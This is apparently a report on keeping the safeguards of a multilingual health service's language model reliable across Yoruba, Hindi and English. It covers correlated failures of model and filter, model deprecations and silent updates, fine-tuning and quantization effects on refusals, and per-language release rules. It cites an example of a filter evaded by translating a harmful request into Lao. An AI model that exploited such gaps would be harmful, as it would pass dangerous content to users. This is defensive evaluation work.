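Yang did not test the safeguards against attackers who adapted to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers around a small open-weight model against such attackers. They found that the layers' failures were not independent, and that much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. In one comparison, the layers together refused 83% of harmless requests, rather than the 60% expected from the rates for single layers. Overlap helps with harmless requests, because two layers that wrongly refuse the same 3% refuse fewer in total than two that each refuse a different 3%.

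### Why Yoruba makes shared failures likelier

Neither experiment was designed to compare languages, but the finding about difficult requests suggests that the same slang, spelling or regional wording in Yoruba can defeat both the model and the filter, because both have learned from little Yoruba text. *SEALGuard* (2025) gives an example in which a filter blocks a harmful request in English but lets the Lao translation through to the model. If the model also fails to refuse the request in Lao, no other safeguard will stop it.

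These invented figures show the effect:

| Harmful Yoruba requests | Share of requests | Model fails | Filter misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Unfamiliar wording | 20% | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| All | 100% | 16% | 22% | 8.8% |

Within each kind of wording, the safeguards fail independently. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives a combined rate of 3.5%, but the actual rate is 8.8% because most failures occur on the same fifth of the requests.

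Translation can add another shared failure. If the service translates each message once and gives only the translation to both the model and the filter, one bad translation can cause errors in both. Giving the filter the original as well reduces that risk.

Aziz and colleagues describe requests that a model answers even though its activations mark them as harmful. A probe on the open-weight model could catch these requests, so it may share fewer of the model's failures. It would not help with harmful requests that the activations don't mark as harmful.

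The service can measure how often the model and the filter fail on the same requests by sending every harmful request to each of them separately, even those the filter would block. The most useful figure is the filter's miss rate on the requests the model fails on. If the model fails on 50 of 1,000 requests and the filter misses 30 of those, 3% get through, whatever the filter's overall miss rate. The service should then test the assembled product, since a translation step or a system prompt can change what the later layers receive.

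### When a closed model changes

A developer can force a retest by retiring a model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 23 November 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. OpenAI promises at least three months for specialised variants and sometimes gives only two weeks for previews. Its usual minimum for generally available models is six months, but its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

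The health service should therefore have its test requests, native-speaking graders and budget ready before a notice arrives. It will probably need them about once a year, since Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* puts the usual time from release to deprecation at around a year. The date a model is withdrawn can also depend on where the service bought access. Claude 3 Haiku left Anthropic's own interface in April 2026 but stayed on Amazon's until September, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026).

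A model can also change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Only five providers documented a way to request one fixed version, and only two marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Even if the model version is fixed, the classifiers around it may still change. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using matched the one in the published safety tests.

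The service should request a fixed model version where it can and record the model name returned with every answer. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the recorded name was the only sign of the change.

Recording names will not reveal every change, so the service also needs a small scheduled test. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change, but they ran each request only a few times, so randomness could also explain the difference. They also cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place and put stray characters into answers, without any change to the interface.

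A new version of a model may refuse more or less often than the old one. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals differed less between generations of one family than between families. Upgrading within a family may therefore be less risky than switching to another developer's model. But even if refusals change little on average, they could still change a lot in a single language, such as Yoruba.

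### Comparing two versions

Two versions can have the same refusal rate and still refuse different requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes:

change rate = requests with a different outcome in the new version / all requests

Suppose each version refuses 285 of 300 harmful Yoruba requests, but the new one answers 12 that the old one refused and refuses 12 that the old one answered. The refusal rate stays at 95%, while the change rate is 24 / 300 = 8%. A native speaker should read the 12 new failures. The change rate does not count requests that both versions answer, even if the new answer is more dangerous, so the service still has to grade the answers.

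*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns that even an unchanged model can give different results, so the service should compare the change rate with the rate between two runs of the old version. *RADE* also recommends using a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one, to guard against improving only on familiar examples.

### When the service makes the change

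Any change to the system prompt or filter should trigger a retest in all three languages, even if the change concerns only one. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automated process that proposed eight changes to the safeguards around Claude Haiku 4.5, tested each for unsafe behaviour and needless refusals, and accepted two. One of the accepted changes told the model not to refuse on general legal grounds when a request fell outside the listed harms. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7%, while unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1%. The process rejected two other clauses because they would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%.

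Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe in ways that an English retest would miss. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small open-weight model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard model then flagged 17.9% of the trained model's answers to harmful Korean requests, up from 5.2% before training, but the researchers detected no change in English. The Korean rise was about as large when they left Korean out of the training data.

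Three native speakers who didn't know which answers came from the trained model confirmed the rise, but found it to be about 40% to 75% as large as the guard had measured. The guard also flagged the model's answers to harmless Korean requests more often after training. If the health service retests with a guard alone, it could mistake a new writing style for new harm. Adding five copies of a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the training data reduced the damage but increased over-refusal.

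A retest in English can show improvement even when a model has become less safe in another language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on harmless data in nine languages, including Hindi. Training Gemma 3 4B in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful English requests. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

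Compression saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on the working memory that a model builds up while reading a conversation. With four bits per number, Mixtral 8x7B refused 38.4% of harmful requests, up slightly from 37.5% before compression, but it answered 15.8% of the requests it had previously refused. For Gemma 2 9B at the same setting, that share was only 0.4%, so the service has to test its own model.

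A steering vector also needs checking when the model's weights change. In *Steering Under Compression* (2026), vectors recalculated after compressing the model to eight bits were almost parallel to the originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.989. At four bits, the lowest similarity was 0.945. An old vector may therefore still work, but similar directions do not guarantee similar refusals. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that fine-tuning can also weaken steering built into the weights. Recalculating the vector takes little compute compared with training, so the service should do that and then repeat its Yoruba test.

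In the open-weight version, changing one step means repeating the later ones. After any new training, the developer has to compress the model again, compute a new vector, train a new probe and set new thresholds. Changing a filter threshold only requires testing the finished product.

### A release rule for each language

Chishti and colleagues recommend writing down limits for each kind of risk, running each test several times and blocking an update if it breaks any limit. The health service can apply the same idea to languages. Suppose it allows an unsafe-response rate of 1% and an over-refusal rate of 3%, and a new version gives these results:

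| | English | Hindi | Yoruba | Average, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 70% | 28% | 2% | |
| Unsafe-response rate | 0.4% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Over-refusal rate | 2.0% | 2.5% | 12.0% | 2.3% |

The average passes both limits, but Yoruba fails both by a wide margin. A rule for each language would catch this:

- The unsafe-response rate must be at most 1% in every language, counting the upper confidence limit as well as the measured rate.
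- The over-refusal rate must be at most 3% in every language, measured the same way.
- At least 95% of test emergencies in every language must lead to a referral that a person answers in that language.
- Native speakers must read every request that was safe in the old version and unsafe in the new one.
- A language that fails keeps the old version or goes to a person. The others can move to the new version.

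The limits in the rule above are examples, and clinicians should set the real ones. Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their own limits by intuition, and that strict limits cause false alarms while loose ones hide failures. The rule sets three limits in each of three languages, which makes nine checks. If each check independently had a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, a sound version would fail at least one 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37). The service can allow one repeat of a failed check with fresh requests, but it should decide that in advance, since repeating a test until it passes would defeat the rule.

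With a closed model, the service can keep the old version only until the provider retires it. If no replacement has passed in Yoruba by then, the service has to send its Yoruba speakers to a person, even though the retired model had met every limit.
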